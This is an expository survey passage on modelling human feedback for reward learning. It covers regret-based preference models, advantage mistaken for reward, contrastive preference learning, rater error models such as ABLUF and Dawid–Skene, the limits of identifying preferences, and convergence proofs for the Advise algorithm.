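The Bradley–Terry formula needs a score for each clip, usually the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people don't judge clips this way. Suppose one clip shows the dog turning into the shortest path and another shows it turning into the longest, and both end before it reaches the bowl. Neither clip contains any reward, so a rater who goes by partial return would have no preference. Most people would prefer the first clip because they can see where the dog is heading.

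Knox and colleagues propose to score each clip by its regret, which is how much worse its actions are than the best ones available:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)] = −Σ A*(s, a).

V*, Q* and A* are the state value, action value and advantage under an optimal policy, and the sum runs over the steps in the clip. The rater prefers clip 1 with probability σ(β(regret₂ − regret₁)), where β may be set to 1. Turning into the shortest path has a regret of 0 and turning into the longest has a regret of 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171, so with β = 10 the rater prefers the clip that turns into the shortest path 85% of the time.

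COACH also treats feedback as an advantage, but relative to the learner's current behaviour. In this view, the advantage is relative to the best possible behaviour, so there is again a hidden target policy, along with a reward function that measures how serious each departure from that policy is.

To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a game in which a delivery van drives around a grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, hitting a sheep costs 50, and most moves cost 1 or 2. The workers then compared pairs of short clips. Excluding those who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these with an average loss (the negative log-probability of the answers) of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer people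 chose. Regret is the better model here, but it leaves most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. The researchers also used each model to infer rewards from the preferences. With small amounts of data, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return did. With larger amounts, both models did so every time.

In theory, preferences based on regret can also identify the best policy in cases where preferences based on partial return can't. Suppose a safe option is worth 0 and a gamble either wins a prize or loses 10 with equal probability, so the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. A rater who never makes mistakes and judges by partial return prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so the learner can't tell if it should gamble. A rater who judges by regret prefers the gamble whenever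 the prize is more than 10, even if the gamble loses. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences based on regret determine which policies are optimal, with or without mistakes by the rater, but not necessarily the reward function itself.

The regret model makes the strong assumption that raters recognise the best behaviour when they see it. *SP3O* (2026) proposes an intermediate model, which assumes only that the rater understands what the policy under evaluation is likely to lead to. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead try to change how people answer. They showed raters in the van game either the regret or the partial return of each clip, and preferences moved towards whichever score the raters saw. Teaching people to calculate a score also worked in that game, but only the training in partial return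 still had a significant effect when people moved on to a different game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to judge regret and then learning a new game tired people out.

### When a learner mistakes advantage for reward

If people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by partial return, it learns an estimate of the optimal advantage and treats it as a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) find in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that this mistake is often harmless. By definition, the best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages. With exact advantages, the highest total a learner can reach is therefore 0, which it gets by always taking the best action. It also learns faster than it would from the true reward, because each step shows immediately whether the action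 was good.

Errors in the estimate cause the trouble. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step leaves the comparisons unchanged, so the learned advantages can easily be too high everywhere. For a dog one step from its bowl, with γ = 0.9, eating has an advantage of 0, stepping away has −0.19, and stepping back has 0. If the learned values are all 0.2 too high, eating earns 0.2 once and ends the task, while stepping away and back earns 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21 each time. A dog that treats these values as rewards therefore never eats. If the values are too low, a learner may instead end a task that it should continue.

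Knox and colleagues checked this explanation in 1,080 simulated training runs, comparing learners that treated the estimates as rewards with learners that took the action with the highest estimated advantage. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of them the better learner was the one the explanation predicted. Letting clips run past the end of the task, with zero reward for each extra step, partly fixes the problem because it pushes the best value in each state towards 0. Taking the action with the highest estimate avoids the problem altogether, since adding a constant doesn't change which action that is.

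This may explain why RLHF works for chatbots even if its model of the rater is wrong. Developers usually treat each reply as a complete task, so the policy is trained to give the reply with the highest score, and scores are never added up over a conversation. This is the correct way to use an advantage. Using the same scores as rewards across many turns could cause the same failure as in the example of the dog that never eats.

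### Learning the policy directly from regret

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, go a step further and remove the advantage function as well. They use a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a policy for staying somewhat random, with a weight τ on the randomness. In this setting the optimal advantage and the optimal policy are two ways of writing the same thing:

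A*(s, a) = τ log π*(a | s).

Substituting this into the regret model gives

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(τ Σ₁ γ^t log π*(a_t | s_t) − τ Σ₂ γ^t log π*(a_t | s_t)),

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ run over the steps of the two clips. The learner adjusts its policy until the actions in preferred clips are suitably more probable than those in rejected ones. Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited data from a rater who follows the regret model, this recovers the optimal policy. DPO is the special case in which each clip is a single step and both start from the same state.

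With limited data, many policies fit equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the clips. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the rejected clips less weight, which breaks the tie in favour of actions in the data. They tested their method on sets of 100 or 500 real human preferences about simulated walking and hopping robots. In one test it scored 109, against 89 for a method that learns a reward first, but in another it scored 48 against 72. They suspect that the preferences in the second test came from one person following preset rules, in which case the regret model would fit them badly.

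*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) notes that regret and optimal advantage differ if the agent acts badly after a good move. Suppose a dog turns into the shortest path but then reaches the food only half the time. The turn has an optimal advantage of 0, because an ideal dog could still get the full value of 0.9 from there. Given how this dog actually continues, the turn's value is only 0.45, so the regret is 0.45. A learner that ignores the difference can mistake poor behaviour for optimal behaviour.

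Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply this correction to language models. Their score is DPO's log ratio plus a term for how far the policy that wrote the text later departs from the wanted one. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of answers to general instructions, a small model trained this way won 55% of length-adjusted comparisons, against 33% with DPO. Kim and colleagues motivate the method with the psychology of human judgement. However, because they trained on synthetic preferences and used other language models as judges, the result is only weak evidence about how people judge, though it is good evidence for the training method.

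### Degrees of quality against right and wrong

SABL's model of the rater can be written with the same exponential formula as these methods, but its exponent depends on whether the label is true, while in reward-rational choice it depends on how much reward the behaviour earns. Suppose a rater chooses between the labels "right" and "wrong", and the true label has value 1 and the false one value 0. If β = ln[(1 − ε)/ε], the rater gives the true label with probability 1 − ε, just as in SABL. With ε = 0.1, β is about 2.2, which is also the weight I-SABL gives an explicit label.

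The table shows the probability that a rater who responds at all says "good" at the fork. SABL's rater has an error rate of 0.1 and equal silence rates, and the reward-rational rater has β = 10.

| Path the dog takes | SABL | Reward-rational, rater expected the middle path | Reward-rational, rater expected the shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 90% | 71% | 50% |
| Middle | 10% | 50% | 29% |
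| Longest | 10% | 31% | 15% |

With enough feedback from the reward-rational rater, the learner can therefore work out how close the middle path comes to the shortest, but it has to know what the rater expected, and it learns about small differences slowly. If the rater instead labels actions right or wrong, SABL needs far fewer signals to find the shortest path.

The probabilities in the two methods' policies also mean different things. In SABL, a 63% probability on the shortest path is the learner's confidence that the rater wants that path. In contrastive preference learning, a policy that takes the shortest path 63% of the time reflects how much better that path is than the others. That number doesn't measure how sure the learner should be, and it would stay near 63% however much data came in.

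### Combining feedback, and the likelihood in use today

Reward-rational choice treats every kind of feedback as evidence about the same reward function, so a learner can combine different kinds by multiplying their likelihoods. Suppose a dog owner either wants food quickly, as at the fork, or doesn't care which path the dog takes. The owner demonstrates the shortest path, which has probability 63% under the first hypothesis and 33% under the second. The owner then prefers a clip of the shortest path to one of the longest, with probabilities of 85% and 50%. If the hypotheses started out equally likely, the first now has a probability of 76%. The calculation assumes that the two pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is known, and the designer must set or estimate β for each kind of feedback.

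The learner can also choose what feedback to ask for next. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations gave the most information at first, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were later better for settling details.

Recent practice is less unified. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz, Geiszl and colleagues trained reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback in ten tasks. They used the Bradley–Terry formula for comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, treating each demonstration as preferred to random behaviour. For ratings from 1 to 10, they instead minimised the squared difference between the reward model's prediction and the rating, which amounts to treating the rating as a numeric reward with normally distributed noise. They combined the kinds of feedback using a group of separate reward models rather than a single posterior.

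The standard likelihood for comparisons is still Bradley–Terry applied to reward. *SP3O* and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues both report that most work scores clips by partial return, and Kim and colleagues say the Bradley–Terry formula is the common choice for language models that reason in steps. Fewer papers use regret, mainly in robotics and other tasks with many steps. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), for example, builds on contrastive preference learning. For chatbots that treat each reply as a complete task, the choice between reward and regret makes little difference, because the two models lead to the same algorithm.

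Single labels also remain competitive. Kim and colleagues compared their regret-based method with KTO, which can learn from answers marked individually as good or bad. KTO's model of the rater comes from psychological research on how people weigh gains and losses. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult prompts, KTO beat the regret-based method by 64% to 60% with the larger of two models and by 30% to 27% with the smaller.

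## Models of rater error and what can be learned about it

Besides constant error rates and Boltzmann choice, researchers use several other models of how raters make mistakes.

| Assumption | Formula | Human failing it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate | A label is wrong with probability ε | Pressing the wrong button, losing attention |
| Error that grows for near misses | An action d steps from the preferred one earns praise with probability proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²) | Overlooking a small departure, or not minding it |
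| Boltzmann choice | The rater prefers the worse of two options with probability 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)), where Δ is the difference in reward | Trouble ranking options of similar value |
| Separate reliability for each rater | Rater j is wrong with probability ε_j | Differences in skill, care or honesty |
| Error that depends on the state | A label is wrong with probability ε(s) | Misunderstanding one part of the task |
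| Shared error | All raters are wrong together with probability ρ(s) | A false belief that everyone holds |

A designer can combine these assumptions, for example by giving each rater a separate β.

### Near misses and the ABLUF algorithm

A constant error rate suits accidental button presses better than mistakes between similar options. Someone adjusting a lamp may say "good" to a setting one notch below their favourite because the two look almost the same. *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) introduces ABLUF (Adaptive Bayesian Learning with Uncertain Feedback), an algorithm for such raters. SABL, by contrast, gives every wrong action the same chance of praise. The paper describes SABL as assuming that raters praise only the best action, which overlooks SABL's error rate.

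In ABLUF the chance of praise follows a bell curve around the rater's preferred action, λ(s):

P(good) = m₊ × exp(−(a − λ(s))²/2σ²)

P(bad) = m₋ × [1 − (1 − δ) exp(−(a − λ(s))²/2σ²)]

The rater stays silent with the remaining probability. m₊ is the chance of praise for the preferred action, and m₋ is the highest chance of criticism, which applies to actions far from the preferred one. The constant δ, set to 0.01, leaves a small chance that the rater criticises even the preferred action. The width σ measures how tolerant or uncertain the rater is.

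The table gives the probabilities for a lamp with ten brightness levels when σ = 1 and m₊ = m₋ = 0.9. The last column is for a SABL rater with an error rate of 0.1 who is silent 10% of the time.

| Steps from the preferred level | Good | Bad | Silence | Good under SABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1% | 9% | 81% |
| 1 | 55% | 36% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 12% | 78% | 10% | 9% |
| 3 | 1% | 89% | 10% | 9% |

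With ABLUF's model, each label also gives the learner information about neighbouring actions. If all ten levels start out equally likely and the rater says "good" to level 5, ABLUF's model gives level 5 a probability of 40% and levels 4 and 6 about 24% each. SABL's model gives level 5 a probability of 50% and the other nine about 6% each.

The bell-curve model handles accidental feedback badly. If the rater presses "good" by accident when the lamp is four steps from the preferred level, the odds of the preferred level against the current one fall by a factor of about 3,000, compared with 9 in SABL. The model also needs actions that lie on a scale. "Up" is not obviously nearer to "left" than to "down", so He and colleagues changed the rat game to have the dog choose one of six points along an edge.

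#### Fitting the policy and the width in turn

ABLUF looks for the policy that makes the feedback record most probable, without knowing m₊, m₋ or σ. I-SABL deals with its two unknown silence rates by averaging over all their possible values. Doing the same in ABLUF would require a triple integral for every update, which He and colleagues consider intractable because the width σ has no upper limit and the integral has no exact solution. The integral would have to be approximated numerically, and the computation required rises steeply with each added unknown. A prior that made very large widths improbable would remove only the first difficulty.

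ABLUF instead alternates between the policy and the width.

1. Start with a random policy and a guess for σ.
2. Take the action that the policy recommends and record the rater's response.
3. Hold σ fixed and update the policy by expectation maximisation as in I-SABL, averaging over m₊ and m₋ instead of the silence rates.
4. Hold the policy fixed and move σ one step in the direction that reduces the error in its predictions.
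5. Return to step 2 until the rater ends the session.

Step 4 has a complication. Step 3 averages over m₊ and m₋ without settling on values for them, so the program cannot predict how often the rater will say "good". It can predict ratios, because m₊ cancels:

P(good after a) / P(good after λ(s)) = exp(−(a − λ(s))²/2σ²).

The program compares this predicted ratio with the ratio in the record. Suppose the rater has praised the preferred level 90% of the time and the next level 50%. The observed ratio is 0.56, which corresponds to a width σ of about 0.92. A current guess of σ = 3 predicts a ratio of 0.95, so it is too wide. Gradient descent, which takes small steps down the slope of the squared error, would lower σ to about 2.7 if this were the only pair of actions. For criticism, the program divides by the rate for the action farthest from the preferred one, so that m₋ cancels too.

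Each half of the procedure depends on the other. If the learner is wrong about the preferred action, another action may have earned more praise, and the observed ratio can exceed 1, a value that no width can produce. In simulations, the fitted width was usually close to the true one, but it was biased when there were nine actions and only 15 responses per state.

### Differences in reward and in confidence

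Distance between actions only approximates how much a mistake matters. Two adjacent lamp settings may differ greatly in value if one is too dim to read by, while two very different routes may be equally good. Boltzmann models use the difference in reward directly, so they also work for actions with no natural order.

A fixed β still treats a hesitant answer and a confident one alike. Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Unification*, ask people to state their confidence in each comparison on a four-point scale. They then use

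P(1 preferred to 2) = Φ((R₁ − R₂)/u),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and u depends on the stated confidence. With a reward difference of 1, the rater almost always picks the better option if u = 0.1, but only 63% of the time if u = 3. Since people mean different things by "confident", each user first answers questions about a given reward function, and the program adjusts u to fit.

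This likelihood makes limited use of an "uncertain" answer. Raters often answer "uncertain" because the two options are about equally good, which is evidence that the difference in reward is small. But a very large u makes the answer almost uninformative, so it does little to correct an earlier estimate that the difference is large.

Lindner (2023), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argues that assuming constant noise is too simple in other ways. A doctor may judge medical advice more carefully than a phone user judges a personal assistant, and a rater's knowledge and motivation can change during a session.

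### Raters with different reliabilities

When several raters label the same items, a learner can compare their labels. The standard method is the Dawid–Skene model from 1979, which estimates the true labels and each rater's error rates together.

Suppose Ann is right 90% of the time and Ben and Cleo are each right 60% of the time. Ann prefers clip A, and the other two prefer clip B. A majority vote picks B, but the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, so A is the better clip with probability 80%.

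The learner can work out these reliabilities without knowing any correct answers. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so Ann agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, while Ben and Cleo agree with each other only 52% of the time. These three agreement rates determine the three reliabilities if the raters err independently and at least one of them is known to be right more often than wrong.

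*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to the comparisons that developers use to train chatbots. Each rater has a table of probabilities C_tk of giving label k when the true label is t. The labels are "first answer better", "second answer better" and "tie", so the table can describe a rater who chooses "tie" too often. The paper fits the model by expectation maximisation.

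1. For each comparison, multiply the prior probability of each true label by the probabilities of all the labels that raters gave, and rescale to get a posterior.
2. For each rater, recalculate the table from the record, counting each comparison in proportion to these posteriors. Update the prior to the average posterior.

The procedure stops at a local optimum. The program then keeps the MAP label for each comparison and discards ties. A rater's reliability score is the probability that the rater gives the correct label, averaged over the three possible true labels.

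Huang and colleagues also give contested comparisons less weight in training. They measure agreement as 1 minus the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote. With equally reliable raters, a 5–0 vote scores 1 and a 3–2 vote scores 0.03. They then convert agreement into a training weight between 0.5 and 1, so even an evenly split comparison keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous one.

The method has no separate measure of how difficult a comparison is. Huang and colleagues expect raters who get many ambiguous comparisons to escape unfair penalties because the program estimates labels and reliabilities together. That protection is only partial, since the same table has to describe a rater's answers to easy and hard questions. A rater-specific β deals with this better, because even a reliable rater will then often err on close calls. According to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning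 from Human Feedback* (2026), this is a common way to model differences between raters:

P(rater j prefers 1 to 2) = σ(β_j(r₁ − r₂)),

where σ is again the logistic function. If all raters share one reward function, their answers can show that Ann's β is twice Ben's, but the absolute values still depend on the scale of the rewards.

#### Several trainers in Advise

The original Advise algorithm requires the consistency C in advance and assumes a single trainer. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) removed both restrictions by using expectation maximisation to estimate a trainer's C for each state and action, then averaging the results into one value per trainer. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) also estimates each trainer's C during learning.

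Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single estimate of each trainer's consistency, C, with a probability distribution. They approximate the posterior with one distribution over the best action in each state and another over each trainer's consistency, and update them in turn. This helps when there are few labels. If a trainer's first two labels are both right, the maximum likelihood estimate of C is 1, so the learner would treat the next label as certain. A distribution over C still allows for mistakes. The policy learned from the environment's reward serves as the prior over actions, so that reward also helps to estimate each trainer's consistency. The learner then requests feedback on the actions it is least certain about.

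### Errors that depend on the state or that everyone makes

Someone who misunderstands one rule of a game may give good advice everywhere else. A learner that uses a single C for all states then trusts the rater too much where that rule applies and too little elsewhere. Scherf, Turan and Koert calculate trust separately for each state in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner receives suggested actions and distrusts a suggestion if any of three signs indicates that it is unreliable.

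- The rater has been inconsistent. Trust is zero if the rater suggested the same action in only half of the last ten cases, 0.6 for eight out of ten, and 1 for ten out of ten.
- Following the suggestion has led to low total reward compared with the best the learner has seen.
- The rater hesitated or showed unusual facial movement before answering.

A rater who repeats the same wrong suggestion scores as fully consistent. In a simulated grid where the rater did this in one state, the first two signs together gave no visible advantage over a method that ignored the state. Adding simulated signs of hesitation helped, but hesitation can reveal errors only if the rater feels unsure when wrong. The reward check requires a reward from the environment, which a learner trained only on feedback doesn't have.

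Dawid–Skene models are equally vulnerable to mistakes that all raters share. Three raters who each err independently 10% of the time will all be wrong on about one label in a thousand, but if they err for the same reason, all three could be wrong on one in ten. Suppose none of the raters watching the dog at the fork knows that the shortest path exists, so they all label the middle path "right". Because they agree almost perfectly, the learner will estimate that they are highly reliable and infer that the middle path is the target. Adding more raters with the same false belief increases the probability it assigns to this wrong answer.

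### Why feedback alone cannot identify errors

Consider a single rater and a choice between two actions, left and up, of which one is correct. The dog tries each ten times. The rater says "good" to left eight times and "bad" twice, and does the reverse for up. Perhaps left is the target and the rater is right 80% of the time. Or perhaps up is the target and the rater is perverse, giving the wrong label 80% of the time. Both explanations give the record the same probability, 0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴, so

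P(left, C = 0.8 | D) / P(up, C = 0.2 | D) = P(left, C = 0.8) / P(up, C = 0.2).

A learner that initially thinks one rater in a hundred is perverse, and has no initial view about the target policy, ends up 99% sure that the target favors left. More labels in the same proportions won't change that. If the learner initially considers both kinds of rater equally likely, it never learns anything about the target.

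If exactly one of four directions is right, the two raters can be told apart, because the reliable rater mostly praises one direction and the perverse rater mostly praises three. But that assumption is part of the prior. Using a group of raters doesn't remove the problem either. The agreement rates between Ann, Ben and Cleo fit reliabilities of 10%, 40% and 40% just as well as 90%, 60% and 60%.

A few questions with known answers would be enough to determine C if it is the same in every state, but if C can vary freely between states, each state needs its own known answer. This is a reason to assume some similarity between states, even when a single C is too simple.

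#### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Even an observer who knows the person's policy π perfectly still has to work out which of the pairs (p, R) satisfying p(R) = π is the right one.

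Some planner produces the person's policy π whatever the reward is, so the observer can't rule out any reward function. For any policy the observer follows on the person's behalf, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss. Watching the person in more environments helps with the usual ambiguity about rewards, but not necessarily with this one.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and show that this favours the wrong ones. Suppose a woman always takes the middle path to a food shop because she doesn't know about the shorter one. Her behaviour also fits these explanations:

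- She has no preferences and takes the middle path out of habit.
- She is perfectly rational, and taking the middle path is all she wants.
- She hates taking the middle path and always does what she hates most.

A program of a few lines can construct each of these explanations from the rater's policy. No correct explanation can be much shorter, because it must also reproduce the policy. The true explanation probably needs extra information about what she knows and how she makes mistakes. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the true explanation adds almost nothing to its length, so comparing explanations by simplicity cannot distinguish what she wants from the opposite.

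Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable programming language in their proof, because program length depends on the language. They also conjecture that the true explanation is complex, and they support this with examples of human bias. The reversal argument doesn't need that conjecture. It applies directly to Boltzmann raters, because a rater with reliability β and reward R behaves exactly like one with −β and −R.

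They conclude that reward learning needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as rational, which observation cannot supply. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. In Bayesian terms, P(π | R) is undefined until someone specifies the probability of each planner. All the rater noise models in this section do that, and even the weak assumption that raters are right more often than wrong excludes the perverse rater.

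#### Estimating β by giving people a known goal

Researchers can justify a noise model by observing people whose goal is known. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tell people which reward function to pursue, collect their feedback, and choose the β that makes this feedback most probable. If the known reward difference between two paths is 0.09 and people prefer the better path in 71 of 100 comparisons, then β is ln(71/29)/0.09, or about 10. If the reward difference were unknown, the comparisons would give only the product of β and that difference.

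Ghosal and colleagues estimate β separately for each kind of feedback, since steering a robot may be harder than comparing two clips. In a study with seven people, they made demonstrations difficult with slippery controls. Using a fitted β instead of the usual value of 1 improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. β also affects which kind of feedback to collect. In simulations, demonstrations gave more information when β was high and comparisons gave more when it was low, because someone choosing almost at random among many paths is likely to show an uninformative one.

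Calibration partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann. It identifies the planner a person uses for an assigned goal, and the designer then assumes that people use the same planner for their own goals. That assumption is more modest than guessing β, and researchers can test it by assigning different goals. It did not always hold for Ghosal and colleagues' simulated people. For those who cared too much about immediate rewards, the fitted β was similar for every goal and improved the results. For those who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, β varied more between goals, and fitting it didn't help. Ghosal and colleagues also acknowledge that getting a person to adopt an assigned reward function can be difficult.

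### When raters want different things

A rater makes an error when their answer doesn't match what they want, which is different from two raters disagreeing because they want different things. Suppose one dog owner prefers the shortest path and another prefers the middle one because it avoids a busy road. Both can label every action correctly by their own preferences and still contradict each other, so the learner has no single target policy to find.

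*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives each rater a separate reward function and models their answers to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, so raters can both make mistakes and disagree. Most training methods still fit one reward function to everyone's answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what that function represents. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything the learner doesn't see that affects an answer, such as who the rater is or what instructions they were following.

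With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry training provably ranks options by their Borda count, a well-known voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating another. If the hidden context only adds random noise with the same distribution to every option, this ranking matches the average value that people place on each option. Given enough data, simple error therefore doesn't distort the ranking, but disagreement among people can change it.

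Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its users are from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grants and 20% gain 20. The average effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2, but 80% of comparisons favor answers that omit the grants, so the chatbot learns not to mention them. If the minority gained only 1 unit, the average would be −0.6, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average value from such comparisons in every case, even with unlimited data.

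Models of rater reliability can make this worse. Low-income students who regularly ask for financial information will disagree with most other raters, and a Dawid–Skene model may estimate that they are usually wrong. If a student's estimated accuracy is 10%, their vote for grant information counts as evidence against that information. Huang and colleagues' measure of agreement has a similar problem. With eight raters on one side and two on the other, agreement is 0.28 if all count equally. If the eight have reliability scores of 0.9 and the two have 0.1, it rises to 0.82, and a real division of opinion looks like a consensus. Huang and colleagues say that their "latent true preference" is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose one correct answer, but the calculation still penalises raters for dissent.

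Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a distribution of values for each option instead of a single number. They tested this on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In a model trained on both sets, the answers themselves accounted for 53% of the variation in value, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. The drop shows that something is missing from the data, but not whether the cause is disagreement or error, because both widen the distribution.

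Repeated questions can help to separate raters' errors from genuine differences in preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes measuring whether each rater gives the same answer at different times, under different wordings and with the options in a different order. It divides the variation in rewards into a part due to inconsistent answers and a part due to differences between consistent raters. A designer could then give less weight to inconsistent raters without penalising people for holding a minority view. This would also avoid needing questions with known answers, which are hard to write when the subject is what people prefer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) finds existing methods of checking raters' work difficult to apply to preference data. Repeated questions detect only errors that vary from one occasion to the next, however, because a rater who makes the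 same mistake every time would still appear to have a genuine preference.

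## Whether the estimates converge when raters are inconsistent

Mistakes that vary from one occasion to the next should cancel out as labels accumulate. Griffith and colleagues make this claim for Advise, the algorithm that turns "right" and "wrong" labels into a probability that an action is optimal. If the rater responds to each action with some probability L above zero, and the consistency C isn't exactly 0.5, they say the learner should eventually choose the optimal policy with probability 1. They state this in one sentence, without a proof. The proof is short, but it needs some assumptions that the sentence leaves out:

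- The rater's errors are independent, so a mistake on one label doesn't make the same mistake more likely on the next.
- The learner knows whether C is above or below 0.5, and C is on the same side of 0.5 in every state.
- The rater labels every action that matters again and again.

### A proof for one action

Advise works with Δ, the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones. Each "right" adds ln(C/(1 − C)) to the log-odds that the action is optimal, and each "wrong" subtracts the same amount. An optimal action gets "right" with probability C, so the average change per label is

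C ln(C/(1 − C)) − (1 − C) ln(C/(1 − C)) = (2C − 1) ln(C/(1 − C)).

Both factors are positive when C is above 0.5 and negative when it is below, so their product is positive unless C is exactly 0.5. For an action that isn't optimal, the average change has the same magnitude but the opposite sign. By the law of large numbers, the log-odds after n labels are close to n times the average change. Their magnitude therefore grows without limit, and the probability goes to 1 for optimal actions and to 0 for the rest. A task with finitely many states and actions has finitely many log-odds to estimate, so eventually all of them have the correct sign.

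Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average differs from its expected value by a given amount, gives an upper limit on how many labels this takes. If C is above 0.5, the probability that Δ does not have the correct sign after n labels is at most exp(−2n(C − 0.5)²). Setting this bound to 5% gives n = ln 20 / [2(C − 0.5)²]. This overestimates the number of labels needed, so the last column of the table gives the approximate number from the exact binomial probabilities.

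| Consistency C | Average change in log-odds per label | Labels that are always enough | Labels needed in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.02 | 600 | 270 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 38 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 17 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 1.76 | 10 | 3 |

These numbers are for one action in one state. Learning takes longer when raters are often silent, because a rater who responds to one visit in ten needs about 380 visits to give 38 labels. A rater who responds less and less and finally stops may never give enough labels.

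### A wrong value for C

The learner rarely knows C exactly. If it assumes a value Ĉ, it calculates the log-odds as Δ ln(Ĉ/(1 − Ĉ)). Any Ĉ above 0.5 makes the logarithm positive, so the sign of the log-odds still depends only on Δ, and the learner reaches the same answer in the limit as it would if it knew C.

Before the estimates converge, the learner's probabilities can be badly wrong if its assumed value Ĉ differs from the rater's true consistency C. For an optimal action, ten labels from a rater with C = 0.8 include eight "right" and two "wrong" on average, a difference of Δ = 6. The learner then gives the action a 77% probability of being optimal if Ĉ = 0.55, and 99.98% if Ĉ = 0.8. If Ĉ = 0.99, a single mistaken "right" leads it to give a bad action a 99% probability of being optimal. Advise multiplies these probabilities by those it has learned from the game score, so early mistakes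 can override the score when Ĉ is too high, and setting it too low gives feedback too little weight.

If the learner assumes a value below 0.5 for a rater who is usually right, it becomes certain of the wrong answer.

### When the assumptions fail

Suppose a rater is right 90% of the time in nine states out of ten, but only 20% of the time in the tenth because of a misunderstood rule. The rater's overall consistency is still 83%. Advise keeps a separate count for each state, so feedback in the other nine doesn't help with the tenth. In that state, each label lowers the log-odds of the correct action on average, so extra feedback makes the learner assign more probability to a wrong action.

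Using a single C also assumes that raters judge correct and incorrect actions equally well. Consider a strict rater who says "right" to 40% of correct actions and 10% of incorrect ones. These labels are informative, but on average each one lowers Δ by 0.2 for the correct action and by 0.8 for the others. A learner that always takes the action with the highest Δ keeps switching, because the Δ of whichever action it takes tends to fall. With one correct action out of four, it chooses that action only about 57% of the time, however long training lasts. If it tried all four equally often, the correct action would end up with the highest Δ.

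Repeated errors are harder to notice. Suppose a rater forms an opinion of each action once, gets 30% of these opinions wrong, and gives the same label every time. Across many actions C is 0.7, but ten labels on one action contain no more information than one. After ten "right" labels, Advise with C = 0.7 gives the action a 99.98% chance of being optimal, when the correct figure is still 70%. Partial repetition also limits how much information extra labels can add. If any two labels on the same action have a correlation of ρ, then n labels are equivalent to n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, this number approaches ten as n grows.

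A learner that follows its best guess gets repeated labels as it acts, because it keeps trying a wrong action until enough "wrong" labels make another action look better. If the rater behaves as the model assumes, the learner eventually settles on the right action in every state it keeps visiting. It doesn't correct its mistakes in states it stops visiting.

Repeated labels also can't distinguish between two tasks that require the same actions in every state the learner visits, so the tasks' relative probability stays the same as in the prior.

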